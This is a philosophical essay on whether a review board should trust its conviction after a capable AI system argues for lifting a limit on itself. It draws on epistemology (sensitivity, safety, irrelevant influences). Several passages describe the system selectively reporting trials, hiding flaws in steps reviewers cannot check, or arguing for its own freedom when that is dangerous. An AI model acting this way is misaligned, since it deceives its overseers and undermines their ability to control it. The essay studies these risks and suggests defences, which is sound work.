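Milgrom acknowledges that his first model is extreme in assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The board is in this position when it has time for only four trial results. A more capable system can produce more trials, precedents and arguments, but the board still has only one afternoon, so its members learn less from each favourable item.

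The members may not know what information the system has, either. If they are unsure whether it ran a particular trial, its silence about that trial could be innocent. *Strategic Argumentation* analyses a game in which a listener can verify each argument but not how many arguments there are. A biased expert in this game exaggerates the case for his preferred option but still reveals some of the unfavourable information. So if the system admits to a few drawbacks of lifting the limit, the board should not take this as proof that it is being candid. The system may also have thought of objections that the members have not, and they can hardly notice if it leaves these out.

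The board knows which conclusion the system argued for, but may not know what goal it was pursuing. Members who regard it as a neutral adviser will assume that it would have mentioned any serious problem, so they will be reassured when it mentions none, even though this should worry them.

Farina and Leccese (2025) note that even in simple experiments, where only one attribute matters, senders frequently withhold bad news and receivers are too optimistic about what they have not heard. In their own experiment, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could report on two attributes instead of one. This is mildly encouraging, but senders still fell far short of the full disclosure that the theory predicts.

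Allowing for selection also takes a great deal of reasoning. To interpret a statement correctly, a listener has to know why the speaker chose it over the alternatives, which in the worst case depends on everything the speaker will say later. The trial example was easy only because the system followed a simple rule that the board knew. In reality, the board members would have to predict how a system that reasons better than they do would have argued if the facts had been different.

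*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes a more familiar version of the problem. Two camps of news sources try to persuade us of opposite views, and we don't know how reliable each source is. If one camp persuades us, we will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's. We need to know which sources to trust to work out what is true, but what we think is true affects which sources we trust. A board has the same problem if it judges the system's reliability by whether its arguments seem right.

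### What happens as persuaders improve

Suppose a persuader's odds of convincing a listener are always four times as high for a true claim as for a false one. The table shows what happens as the persuader becomes more skilled, for a listener who starts out 20 percent confident in the claim.

| Success with false claims | Success with true claims | Likelihood ratio if convinced | Probability if convinced | Probability if not convinced |
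|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 3.5 | 47% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 | 23% | 7% |
| 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 21% | 6% |

The ratio falls towards 1 even though true claims remain easier to argue for, because success with true claims cannot go above 100 percent. The truth advantage alone doesn't show how much evidence a conviction provides. It is 30 percentage points in both the second and third rows, but the ratio is 2.5 in one and 1.6 in the other.

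The last column shows that a persuader's failures are more informative the more skilled it is. If a system that almost always wins cannot convince the board, the most likely explanation is that it had a bad case. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he writes that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. Hearing how weak the opposing case is should make a person more confident.

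*On self-deception*, a forum post, imagines the extreme case of persuasive skill, in which a superintelligent AI writes a library of books for one particular reader. The AI designs each book to convince him of a different religion, or of atheism, even though he knows the book's purpose. He picks a book by rolling dice, reads the case for Zoroastrianism, and becomes a sincere Zoroastrian.

When a friend objects, the convert defends himself quite well. He once read a book that set out to prove Gödel's theorem, a famous result in mathematical logic. That book also argued only for a conclusion it started from, yet the theorem is true. He adds that one book in the library may well argue for a true position using only valid reasoning, and he believes he read that one. But he would presumably have believed the same of any other book selected by the dice. One commenter replies, much as Alexander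 would, that the convert should not have changed his mind because of a book he expected to be compelling either way.

The ratio stays high, rather than falling to 1, in fields where false claims keep failing no matter how skilled the persuader is. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a reliable proof checker will reject every supposed proof of a false statement. Nobody can prove in this way that lifting the limit is safe, but the board can make parts of the system's case harder to fake. It can get the complete record of trials directly from the test environment, so that the system cannot choose which results to show. It can also have an engineer repeat some trials, restrict how much the system may write, and take a month to decide instead of an afternoon.

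Greater ability could also help true claims more than false ones. A more capable system may find better evidence for a true claim, or explain a difficult argument so clearly that the members can check it themselves. The ratio then depends on whether these abilities grow faster than the system's ability to make false claims look equally well supported. The fourfold advantage in the table is invented. To measure the real one, researchers would have to assign persuaders to true and false claims and count how often they succeed with each.

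## The case against the test: good reasons survive the chance of having been misled

Both views so far judge a conviction by how often the persuader succeeds. Critics of the test think a listener can ignore this rate if the reasons she actually heard are good.

### The teacher and the idle deceiver

A mathematics teacher tells a pupil that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. She gives him Euclid's proof. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, you get a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of those primes, so the result isn't divisible by any of them. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime is missing from the list. The pupil follows each step and sees that no finite list can be complete.

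A teacher who showed a twelve-year-old why no list of primes can be complete could instead have convinced him that the primes run out. There are 25 primes below 100 but only 14 between 900 and 1,000. Larger numbers have more possible divisors, so it can seem that beyond some point no number is prime. The figures are right, and he would probably have accepted the conclusion. The answer to the test's question is therefore yes, but it is hard to see anything wrong with the belief he actually has. He knows why no list can be complete, and that reason would be just as good if his teacher were a habitual liar.

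In the second case, a woman looks at the working thermometer in her hall and believes it is 18 degrees. Her neighbour has secretly fitted a switch that makes the thermometer show 18 whatever the temperature, and he plans to press it if the hall gets any colder. The hall stays at 18 degrees, so he never does. Her belief is not sensitive, because she would still have believed it was 18 degrees if it had been 15. But she read the temperature off a working thermometer, and critics of the test say that a deceiver who never pressed his switch cannot have spoiled her belief.

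This case is less clear than the pupil's. If the hall has stayed at 18 degrees or above for months, the neighbour hardly matters, but if the heating was about to fail, she was lucky. The pupil can also recheck the proof without his teacher, while the woman cannot see whether anyone has tampered with the thermometer.

That difference matters once the pupil and the woman learn they might have been misled. If the pupil hears that his teacher enjoys fooling her classes, he can recheck the proof and go on believing it. If the neighbour confesses that he has pressed the switch on about half the days this winter, the woman should no longer be confident about the temperature, even if he left the switch alone today.

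### London or Peking, Oxford or Harvard

Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly as it applies to upbringing and education. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as something that affected the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. The side a persuader argues for is irrelevant in this sense if someone chose it without regard to the facts.

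John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that a man who belongs to the Church of England because he grew up in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had grown up in Peking. Mill was criticising people who admit that they can make mistakes but feel certain of whatever everyone around them believes. Which people surround someone is an accident, so their agreement is a poor guarantee that a belief is true. Mill still thought people may act on an opinion as true if everyone has been free to contest it and nobody has refuted it, and he did not conclude that the Londoner should give up his religion. For Mill, "I would have believed otherwise" is a reason to look for objections, which a board that has heard one speaker for one afternoon has not yet done.

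The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, found the thought more disturbing. He grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument the other hasn't heard, but each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs if they had swapped homes.

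Cohen took a less emotional example from his own education. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. Philosophers from Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers from Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and suspected that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

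He set out the problem as an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe something rather than a rival claim if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival claim.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who grew up with the rival belief.

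It seems to follow that many of the beliefs people grew up with are irrational. Cohen means that upbringing explains why these people differ from people with the rival belief, even if they have grounds for their belief and have reflected on them. This argument does not undermine the belief of someone who grew up thinking that the earth is round. He would have believed it was flat if his parents had taught him so, but he can reasonably say that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming.

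Cohen was not sure his argument was sound, and he warned that if it is, we would have to give up many beliefs besides religious and political ones. The argument applies to the review board if we imagine an identical board that the system has persuaded to keep the limit. Each board has heard a polished case, and the member has to say why the one she heard was better. The pupil can do this for Euclid's proof, and the believer in a round earth can do it for his evidence.

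White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, and this memory also supports the belief. So the board can't be criticized just because the system's arguments caused its belief, since good arguments ought to cause belief.

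According to Vavova, White thinks Cohen's worry is really about disagreement. Other intelligent people have considered the same arguments and rejected the distinction, which would be troubling wherever Cohen had studied. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would produce students who reject the distinction if it had any. He grants that Cohen should still worry. One possible explanation is that able philosophers can make a strong case for their views even when those views are false, which is very close to the board member's fear. White replies that this worry is also about disagreement, so "I would have believed otherwise" adds no separate reason for doubt.

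Vavova disagrees, because an influence can be worrying even when nobody dissents. If a dictator brainwashed an entire country, a citizen who found out would take no comfort in everyone else's agreement. Likewise, the other nine members' agreement should not reassure the board member, since the same system persuaded them all.

### When a believer may call it luck

If only good reasons matter, a believer can be glad to have come across them. Vavova attributes this view to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who would allow a person with good reasons to "count it as a piece of luck" that her upbringing led her to them. The board could likewise call it lucky that the system had argued for the right side.

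Vavova thinks this goes too far. If she learned that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, as she would if an atlas said the capital was Augusta. The hypnosis is evidence about her rather than about Maine, but she cannot reasonably ignore it any more than she could ignore the atlas.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, allows the appeal to luck in only some cases. Suppose Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each are too easily impressed by their own professors. An Oxford graduate who learns this should become less confident about the distinction, because he has probably failed to follow his own standards.

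Elga compares him to a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her judgement while she feels well. She should now be much less confident in her calculation, even if the altitude has not affected her and her sums are correct, because she cannot tell by her own judgement whether they are.

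In a second version of the story, the two universities teach different standards, and the graduates of each apply theirs perfectly. Elga thinks the Oxford graduate may then keep his belief and consider himself lucky. He argues from the case of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was an infant to decide which of two drugs to give her. One would make arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive to her, and the other less. Jill can reasonably accept that this happened, since her parents can show her the drugs and a film of the toss, and she will still have some opinion about God afterwards. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement that a coin toss had shaped, she could never reasonably accept what her parents showed her. Elga attributes any remaining unease to a general sceptical worry, which the coin toss brings to mind but does not strengthen.

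In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replies that a person's own standards may require her to become less confident. He compares two people who believe that God gave them their standards of reasoning. One thinks God chose the right standards out of benevolence, and the other thinks he chose by tossing coins. Neither has independent proof that her standards are right, but only the first can explain why they would be. People normally count it against a theory if it treats a striking success as an accident, so in many cases the second person should be less confident in her standards and in the beliefs that rest on them.

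A board that says it was lucky is in a similar position to the second person. It believes it ended up with the truth, but if someone assigned the system its side at random, nothing explains why the system argued for the true side.

### Possible error and probable error

Vavova's answer depends on the difference between learning that an error is possible and learning that it is probable. In her main example, a volunteer watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then reveal that half the volunteers saw a version of the video with subliminal cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data. Everyone in that half found the data compelling. The experimenters will not say which version she saw.

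The volunteer has a 50 percent chance of having seen the subliminal cues, so she cannot reasonably argue that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore be in the half who were not misled. An experimenter may dismiss the thought that such cues shaped her own view, because although this could happen to anyone, she has no particular reason to think it happened to her.

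Her chance may be higher, because her conviction is evidence that she saw the cues. If only 40 percent of the other half found the data compelling, then 100 of every 140 convinced volunteers, or 71 percent, had seen the cues.

Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from this example. Under this principle, a person must revise her confidence in a claim, as far as she can, to the extent that she has "good independent reason to think" that she is mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of the claim and of the arguments and evidence for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as believing something false. The principle sets no fixed amount of revision, because that depends on how strong the reason is and how large an error it points to.

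By this principle, Cohen should probably have become less confident. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, and still did after his years at Oxford. Yet their graduates tended to reach opposite conclusions. If there is a fact of the matter, one group is wrong, and Cohen has no reason to think it is the Harvard group unless he relies on the disputed arguments.

Cohen could keep his belief if he had some other reason to distrust Harvard. Vavova imagines that W. V. Quine, Harvard's famous critic of the distinction, was enormously charismatic, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. Harvard's students would then be more likely to have been swayed by a professor's charisma, and Cohen could know this without assuming that the distinction is sound.

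For Vavova, then, "I would have believed otherwise" does not undermine a belief by itself. It does so when, together with what else the person knows, it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken.

### How defenders of the test reply

Defenders of the test can accept Vavova's principle and use it against the critics. They agree that the board may have heard good reasons. But the members can know this only by judging the reasons good, and the system could have fooled that judgement. If the members cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones on this subject, they have evidence about themselves that bears on everything they came to believe that afternoon.

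Suppose the member learns that the system has argued about similar limits before other boards, taking sides assigned by a coin toss, and that it convinced nine boards in ten whether its side was true or false. To assess her position independently, she has to set aside the system's arguments and the conclusion she drew from them. Being convinced by such a system is no evidence, so she is left with her prior of 20 percent. There is then an 80 percent chance that her new belief is false, which is a good independent reason to revise it.

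She may answer that this argument, unlike the ones that misled other boards, really was sound. But every misled board could say the same just as sincerely, so her saying it doesn't help show that hers is one of the lucky boards. Like the volunteer with the puppy, she would be using the belief in question to show that nothing had gone wrong in forming it.

Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, notes that people are not supposed to judge their own cases in law, but often have to judge their own thinking. A defender of the test would add that when they do, they should at least not count the disputed verdict as evidence.

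Even if the argument was sound, that does not help the critics. The pilot's calculation may also be correct, but she should still doubt it while she is at risk of hypoxia. Similarly, a board member who has heard an excellent argument can be unreasonable to trust it if she has strong evidence that a bad one would have seemed just as good to her.

This reply has limits. Evidence that someone is unreliable on one subject is little reason to distrust them on another. Alexander's experience with theories of ancient history gave him no reason to doubt his arithmetic. The member also needs actual evidence, not just the thought that a clever system might be able to fool her. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, but they did not test whether listeners could tell a sound technical argument from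 an unsound one.

### What people learn from teachers

Critics answer that the defenders' reasoning would undermine most of what anyone has learned from a teacher. A ten-year-old who learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen would have believed her teacher just as readily if he had said hydrogen and nitrogen, because she could not have told the difference. Most adults are in the same position with most of what they know about chemistry, history or distant countries. If all these beliefs are suspect, the test is a form of general scepticism, and the board member has no special reason to worry about the system.

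A defender can reply that the child's teacher could have misled her but was unlikely to. He teaches from a book that chemists have checked, and colleagues or parents would notice if he made things up. If 98 of every 100 things he teaches are true, a child who believes all of them will be right 98% of the time, even though she can't spot the false ones. Her success depends entirely on what he chooses to teach. She could not rely on him this way if a coin toss decided what he taught, or if he gained something by having her believe it. The board has to ask whether it has a similar reason to trust the system's choice of side.

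The critics can add that the child's reasons for trusting her teacher come from her parents, other teachers and books, and that she would have believed them too if they had been wrong. If she needs an independent reason to trust each source, she will eventually run out of sources. White is suspicious of any such requirement, because sceptics use it to argue that nobody knows anything. He concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning without an independent reason to trust it.

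Vavova avoids this by rejecting a stricter principle, on which a person must revise her confidence whenever she *lacks* good independent reason to think that she is not mistaken. Vavova's own principle requires revision only when a person has good reason to think that she *is* mistaken. Vavova illustrates the difference with an imaginary Cohen whose every belief rests on the distinction he learned at Oxford. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to assess himself with. He would have to revise his confidence under the stricter principle but not under Vavova's.

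The child can therefore keep her beliefs about chemistry, since she has no evidence that her teacher is unreliable. Some other beliefs learned from teachers do become doubtful. Cohen's professors, for example, were honest experts, but equally good experts elsewhere were teaching the opposite. Vavova accepts this narrower scepticism, which is much less alarming than having to doubt everything learned at school. Her principle also demands less of the board than the strictest version of the test does. If the members know nothing about how persuasive the system would have been on the other side, they may keep their conviction until they find evidence against their own reliability.

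### Checking an argument and feeling convinced by it

Much of the dispute depends on what the listener can do with an argument. Two pupils might hear Euclid's proof and be equally certain afterwards. One could explain why each step follows from the last, while the other found the teacher clear and confident and felt that it all made sense.

The teacher could also have added a false step, claiming that multiplying the first few primes together and adding 1 always gives a prime. The first five results are 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. The sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Euclid's proof still works, because it requires only a prime that is missing from the list, and both 59 and 509 are missing. The first pupil might have caught the mistake by asking why the result had to be prime, while the second would have accepted the claim.

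The critics are right about the first pupil, because his belief rests on steps he can check. It does not matter that his teacher could have fooled him with a vaguer argument about primes becoming rare. But the defenders are right about the second pupil. Apart from any reason he has to trust his teacher, he has only a feeling of conviction, and he would have had the same feeling about the false version.

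Checking is also a matter of degree. Suppose the system has a flawless argument if lifting the limit is safe, and an argument with exactly one flaw if it is dangerous. The board member checks the argument and finds nothing wrong. The table shows how confident she should then be that lifting the limit is safe, assuming she started at 20 percent and never sees flaws that aren't there.

| Chance that she would catch a flaw | Likelihood ratio if she finds none | Her probability that lifting the limit is safe |
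|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

If she can reliably check 60 steps out of 100, and a flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, she belongs in the third row. But a system that knows what she understands could put the flaw in one of the other 40 steps, which would put her in the first row. She also has to estimate her chance of catching a flaw from something other than how convincing this argument seemed, for the same reason that the pilot can't rule out hypoxia by checking whether her own arithmetic looks right to her.

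She will probably be able to check only some of the steps in the system's case. She can count how many trials passed, for example, but she may have to take the system's word that the trials resemble normal operation. If the steps she can check are enough to establish the conclusion, she need not worry that the system could have misled her about something else. If the conclusion also depends on a step she cannot check, it is only as secure as her reasons for trusting that step. She could ask an engineer to examine it, as long as the engineer does not simply ask the system.

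## Which counterfactual matters: a different side or different facts

When the board member asks whether the system could have convinced her that the limit must stay, she imagines the same facts but a system that argues the other side. Sensitivity concerns a case in which the facts are different, so that lifting the limit is dangerous, but the system still argues that it is safe. The two cases are easy to confuse because the system misleads the board in both.

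The system can argue either side, and lifting the limit is either safe or dangerous, so there are four possible meetings. The table uses a letter for the system's chance of convincing the board in each one, and a and b mean the same as before.

| | Lifting the limit is safe | Lifting the limit is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The system argues that it is safe | a (the board comes to believe a truth) | b (the board comes to believe a falsehood) |
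| The system argues that it is dangerous | c (the board comes to believe a falsehood) | d (the board comes to believe a truth) |

The real meeting was in the top row, but the board doesn't know which column. The likelihood ratio a/b compares the two cells in that row, while the test moves down a column. If lifting the limit is safe, the member is asking about c; if it is dangerous, she is asking about d, the chance that the system would have talked her into the truth.

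### When one question can stand in for the other

The member needs b, but the test gives her c. The two are the same if the system is equally successful at arguing for either claim when that claim is false. This is a fair assumption in Yudkowsky's auction because the two boxes carry the same kinds of clues. An arguer who can convince bidders that an empty box A holds the diamond can presumably do the same with an empty box B.

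In other cases, the persuader has better evidence for one side. Suppose a roofer takes a homeowner up to the attic and shows her daylight coming through a hole. He could have convinced her that the roof was sound by coming down the ladder and saying so. But if the roof had been sound, he would have had no hole to show her. So the answer to the test's question is yes, but her belief is still sensitive to the condition of the roof.

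Now suppose the roof is sound and the roofer tells her so from the ladder. He could not have convinced her that it had a hole, because she would have asked to see it. The answer to the test's question is a reassuring no. But if there had been a hole, he could still have convinced her that the roof was sound, so her belief is not sensitive.

The board could make either mistake. Suppose the case for lifting the limit is the easier one to make, so the system wins 80 percent of the time when it falsely argues that lifting the limit is safe (b) and only 20 percent when it falsely argues the opposite (c). A member who applies the test will conclude that the system probably could not have convinced her of the opposite. Yet if a is 90 percent, the likelihood ratio is only 90/80, or about 1.1. Now suppose the board is easy to frighten, so that c is 90 percent and b is 10 percent. If a is still 90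 percent, the ratio is 9, which is enough to take her from 20 percent to 69 percent, but the test would lead her to distrust her conviction.

She would do better to ask whether the system would still have convinced her that lifting the limit was safe if lifting it had been dangerous. This is harder than imagining a speech for the other side, because she has to work out what the trials would have shown and how the system could have used those results.

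The switched side does have a place in Nozick's own theory. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a reprinted part of his 1981 book, imagines a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain. They give him the belief that he is in a tank. The belief is true, and it is sensitive, because outside the tank he would not have it. But the operators could have given him any belief, including the false one that he was not in a tank, and he would have accepted that too. Nozick concludes that the man does not know where he is, and adds a condition that philosophers now call adherence:

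p □→ B(p)

Nozick's second condition is that if the claim were true, the person would believe it. Since the claim is in fact true, he takes this to mean that the person also believes it in the nearby worlds where it is true. He used "sensitivity" for both conditions together, but according to *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, the word now usually refers to the first alone.

Nozick applies adherence to a case from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later, every newspaper and broadcaster in the country falsely denies the story. One man happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. If he had heard them, he would have changed his mind like everyone else, so Nozick says he does not know that the dictator is dead. If lifting the limit really is safe, the board member's question is also about adherence, because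 she is asking whether she would still have believed the truth if the system had argued against it.

A belief without adherence can still be good evidence. The newspapers would hardly have reported the dictator's death in the first place if he had been alive. If people hold a certain belief in 10 percent of the cases where it is true, because someone usually talks them out of it, and in 0.1 percent of the cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 100. So even someone who accepts Nozick's account of knowledge cannot infer from "I could have been talked out of it" that the conviction is worthless.

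### What the persuader would have argued

A good surgeon could probably talk many of her patients into operations they don't need. Few worry about this, because they think she wouldn't try. "Could have convinced me of the opposite" describes an ability, and how much the ability matters depends on how the persuader chooses a side.

So far, the calculations have assumed that someone fixed the system's side without regard to the facts. To drop this assumption, let h, which earlier stood for the claim itself, now be the chance that the persuader argues for the claim if it is true. Let l be the chance that the persuader argues for it if it is false. The board has observed two things, that the system argued for the claim and that it succeeded. If the claim is true, the chance of both is h × a. If it is false, the chance is l × b. The likelihood ratio is therefore

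(h × a) / (l × b)

If h and l are equal, they cancel, and the ratio is a/b as before.

Suppose a persuader can convince anyone of anything, so a and b are both 1, but it investigates each question first and argues for the answer it finds. If that answer is wrong one time in twenty, h is 0.95, l is 0.05 and the ratio is 19. The member should move from 20 percent to 83 percent, even though the same persuader would certainly have convinced her of the opposite if it had tried.

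All of this evidence comes from the persuader's choice of side, since h/l is 19 and a/b is 1. The board would have learned as much from a one-line note that lifting the limit is safe as it did from an afternoon of figures and precedents. The members have taken the persuader's word for it, even if they feel that they have weighed an argument. That can be reasonable, as it is for a child who learns chemistry from a good teacher. But they should spend less time on how convincing the argument was and more on why the system argued for that side.

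The table applies the formula to four persuaders, for a member who starts at 20 percent.

| Persuader | h | l | Her new probability if a and b are both 100% | Her new probability if a is 90% and b is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who argues for what she has found and errs one time in twenty | 95% | 5% | 83% | 93% |
| An advocate who works for whichever client calls first | 50% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
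| A system that argues for lifting every limit | 100% | 100% | 20% | 43% |
| A system that argues for lifting limits mainly when this is dangerous | 30% | 90% | 8% | 20% |

In the last row, the persuader's choice of side is a warning. This could happen if the system gained from losing a limit only when the limit was stopping it from doing harm.

The board may not know which row applies. Suppose the members think there is a 90 percent chance that the system behaves like the expert and a 10 percent chance that it argues for lifting every limit, and that it always convinces them. Averaging the two rows gives an h of 95.5 percent and an l of 14.5 percent, so the ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, and the member should be 62 percent confident instead of 83. If the two possibilities are equally likely, she should be only 32 percent confident. These figures assume that the system's aims are unrelated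 to whether lifting the limit is safe. If a system that would argue for its own freedom regardless of the facts is also more dangerous to free, the evidence is even weaker.

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) gives a reason for judging a source by how it behaves in both columns. He imagines looking at his watch on the morning of his wedding, seeing that it is ten to nine, and realising that he will be late. He would love this belief to be false, yet he urgently wants to know the time, and he wants the right answer *whatever* the time is. Piller concludes that people, as seekers of truth, have an interest in being able to tell one state of affairs from another, not in whether a particular belief is safe.

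By this standard, the board should ask how likely it is to end up with the right answer when lifting the limit is safe and when it is dangerous. Suppose each persuader always takes a side and always convinces the board. The expert leaves the board with the right answer 95 percent of the time in both cases, and the advocate does so half the time in both. The system that argues for lifting every limit always leaves the board with the right answer when lifting is safe and never does when it is dangerous. All three could have convinced the member of the opposite, so they all get the same result on the test.

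### How close the opposite argument was

Whether a belief is safe depends on what could *easily* have happened. If the system could easily have convinced the board of the false answer, the board's belief is unsafe, even if the system actually argued for the true one.

An honest expert who has studied the trial records would take the other side only if the records, or her reading of them, had been different. If the records are clear, neither could easily have been different, so the board's belief is safe. If they are finely balanced, one slip in her analysis might have put her on the wrong side, so the belief is less safe even though she is just as honest.

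The hired advocate could easily have argued the opposite. If opponents of the change had called him an hour before its supporters did, he would have spoken for them. A board that believes whatever he argues could easily have believed something false, so its belief is unsafe even when he happens to be right.

An AI system whose aims are unknown could resemble either of them. It may have based its position on the trial records. Or an operator may have set its side with one sentence of instructions, and a different sentence would have made it argue the opposite. The board could hear the same argument either way, so the members can't tell whether their belief is safe by listening more carefully.

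An instruction that could easily have been different still matters, even if the operator wrote it weeks before the meeting and the system could not have argued anything else by that afternoon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports this. Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked just as red, Sally does not know that the shoes are red. This is true even if the owner stocked the shelves before she arrived, because a world can count as close for safety even though its history differs from ours.

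Sensitivity concerns what *would* have happened, so a belief can be sensitive without being safe, as with Mary and her faulty thermometer. In *Safety, sensitivity and differential support*, Zalabardo (2017) thinks this can happen only because philosophers check safety across a range of worlds but check sensitivity only in the nearest worlds where the claim is false. He proposes checking sensitivity across a range as well, starting from those nearest worlds, which makes every sensitive belief also safe. His stricter reading suits the board. If the system would have failed to convince the members of a falsehood only because a sharp-eyed engineer happened to attend that day, they should not take much comfort from this, since it would have succeeded on most other days.

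### What counts as the same method

Both sensitivity and safety depend on how we describe the board's method. If the method is "listening to this system", we can imagine the system arguing the other side, but if it is "listening to this system argue for lifting the limit", the side is fixed and we imagine different facts instead. If the members' method was "checking each step of this proof", the system's aims and skill don't matter, as long as the members really can check each step.

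Describing the method differently can even reverse the verdict. Take the expert who can convince anyone of anything but always argues for the truth. If the method is listening to her, the board's belief is sensitive, because she would have argued that lifting the limit was dangerous if it had been. If the method is listening to her argue that lifting the limit is safe, the belief is insensitive, because we have to imagine her arguing this when it is false, and she would still have convinced the board.

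The generality problem is philosophers' name for the lack of a rule for choosing between such descriptions. Nozick offered a partial rule. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that two methods can differ only if the person using them can notice the difference. Williamson and Pritchard reject this, partly because people can be mistaken about which method they are using. For Williamson, someone who drinks pure water has a different basis for believing that the water is pure than someone who drinks water with an undetectable toxin.

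Defenders and critics of the test disagree in a similar way about what counts as the same method. If listeners cannot tell a sound argument from a fake, then under Nozick's rule they use a single method whichever one they believe, and that method often fails. For Williamson, following a sound argument could be a different method from falling for a fake, even if the two feel the same. The pupil who can check Euclid's proof does well on either view, because he would notice a missing step. The dispute matters only for listeners who can't tell the difference, who are also the ones who need the test.

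Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, discusses a case from Goldman that helps the critics. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. If the dachshund had not been there, a wolf would have been, and Oscar would have mistaken it for a dog. Hirvelä thinks Oscar still knows that he is looking at a dog, because a wolf looks quite different from a dachshund and Oscar's ability to recognise dachshunds does not depend on how well he recognises wolves. By the same reasoning, a board that has followed a rigorous argument need not worry that a vaguer one would have fooled it. But this helps only if the two arguments look different to the board, so it does not cover a persuader who can make a vague argument look rigorous.

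Some defenders of safety respond to difficult cases by including more of the outside world in the method. In one such case, from Comesaña, Juan asks Judy the way to a party, and she correctly directs him down the road to the left. The host wants to avoid a man called Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party to another house. Juan nearly came dressed as Michael. If he had, Judy would have told him the same thing, and it would have been false. Comesaña thinks Juan knows where the party is even though his belief could easily have been false, which would mean that knowledge does not require safety.

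Thomas Grundmann, who defends safety, replies that Juan's method was to rely on a *sincere* Judy. Because Juan expected her to be sincere and she was, her sincerity stays fixed when we imagine what else could have happened. If she had deceived him, he would have been using a different method, so that case does not count. Grundmann points out that people judge instruments the same way, and don't call a compass unreliable because it fails next to a strong magnet. In his view, the method depends on what normally causes beliefs of that kind, what the person means to rely on, and the conditions for which an ability such as eyesight developed.

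Hirvelä objects to building so much into the method. Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box and reads his temperature correctly, unaware that all the others are broken. If his method is using *this working thermometer*, his belief is safe, but he was obviously lucky. Grundmann imagines a very similar case, in which Olivia reads the only working clock in a region full of dummies, and he finds it natural to say that her method is reading a genuine clock. Both philosophers defend safety, but they disagree about whether the method should include the fact that the instrument works.

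Even if Grundmann is right about knowledge, the board cannot use his answer. If the system is honest and the members trust it to be honest, their method is listening to an honest system, and that method is safe. If the system is dishonest, they used a different method, which probably isn't safe. To tell which method they used, they would already have to know whether the system is honest, and its honesty is what they are trying to establish.

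Hirvelä's own proposal is more useful to them. He counts a belief as safe if the person could not easily have reached a false answer to *the same question* through the same reliable ability. Mistakes on other questions don't matter, so the board's belief about the limit can be safe even if the system is often wrong about football. But the definition does cover the mistake that worries the board member, because "lifting the limit is dangerous" is the other possible answer to the board's question. So if lifting the limit is in fact safe, and the system could easily have taken the other side, Hirvelä's version of safety and the board member's test are almost the same.

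### Claims that could not have been false

There is no possible world with finitely many primes, so there is nothing to find out about what the pupil would have believed in one. The sensitivity condition therefore cannot stop any belief in a necessary truth from counting as knowledge, as Zalabardo notes, not even a lucky guess. Nozick accepted that his condition could not help explain what it takes to know a theorem.

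We can still imagine the persuader switching sides here, because a teacher can argue that there are finitely many primes even though this is true in no possible world. Safety can also handle theorems if it is read more widely, as Williamson and Pritchard do, because a method that happened to produce a theorem might easily have produced a false statement instead.

The likelihood ratio needs a similar adjustment. A listener who cannot prove a theorem may reasonably be 50 percent confident in it, even though it is true in every possible world. For her, b is the share of similar but false statements that the persuader could get her to accept.

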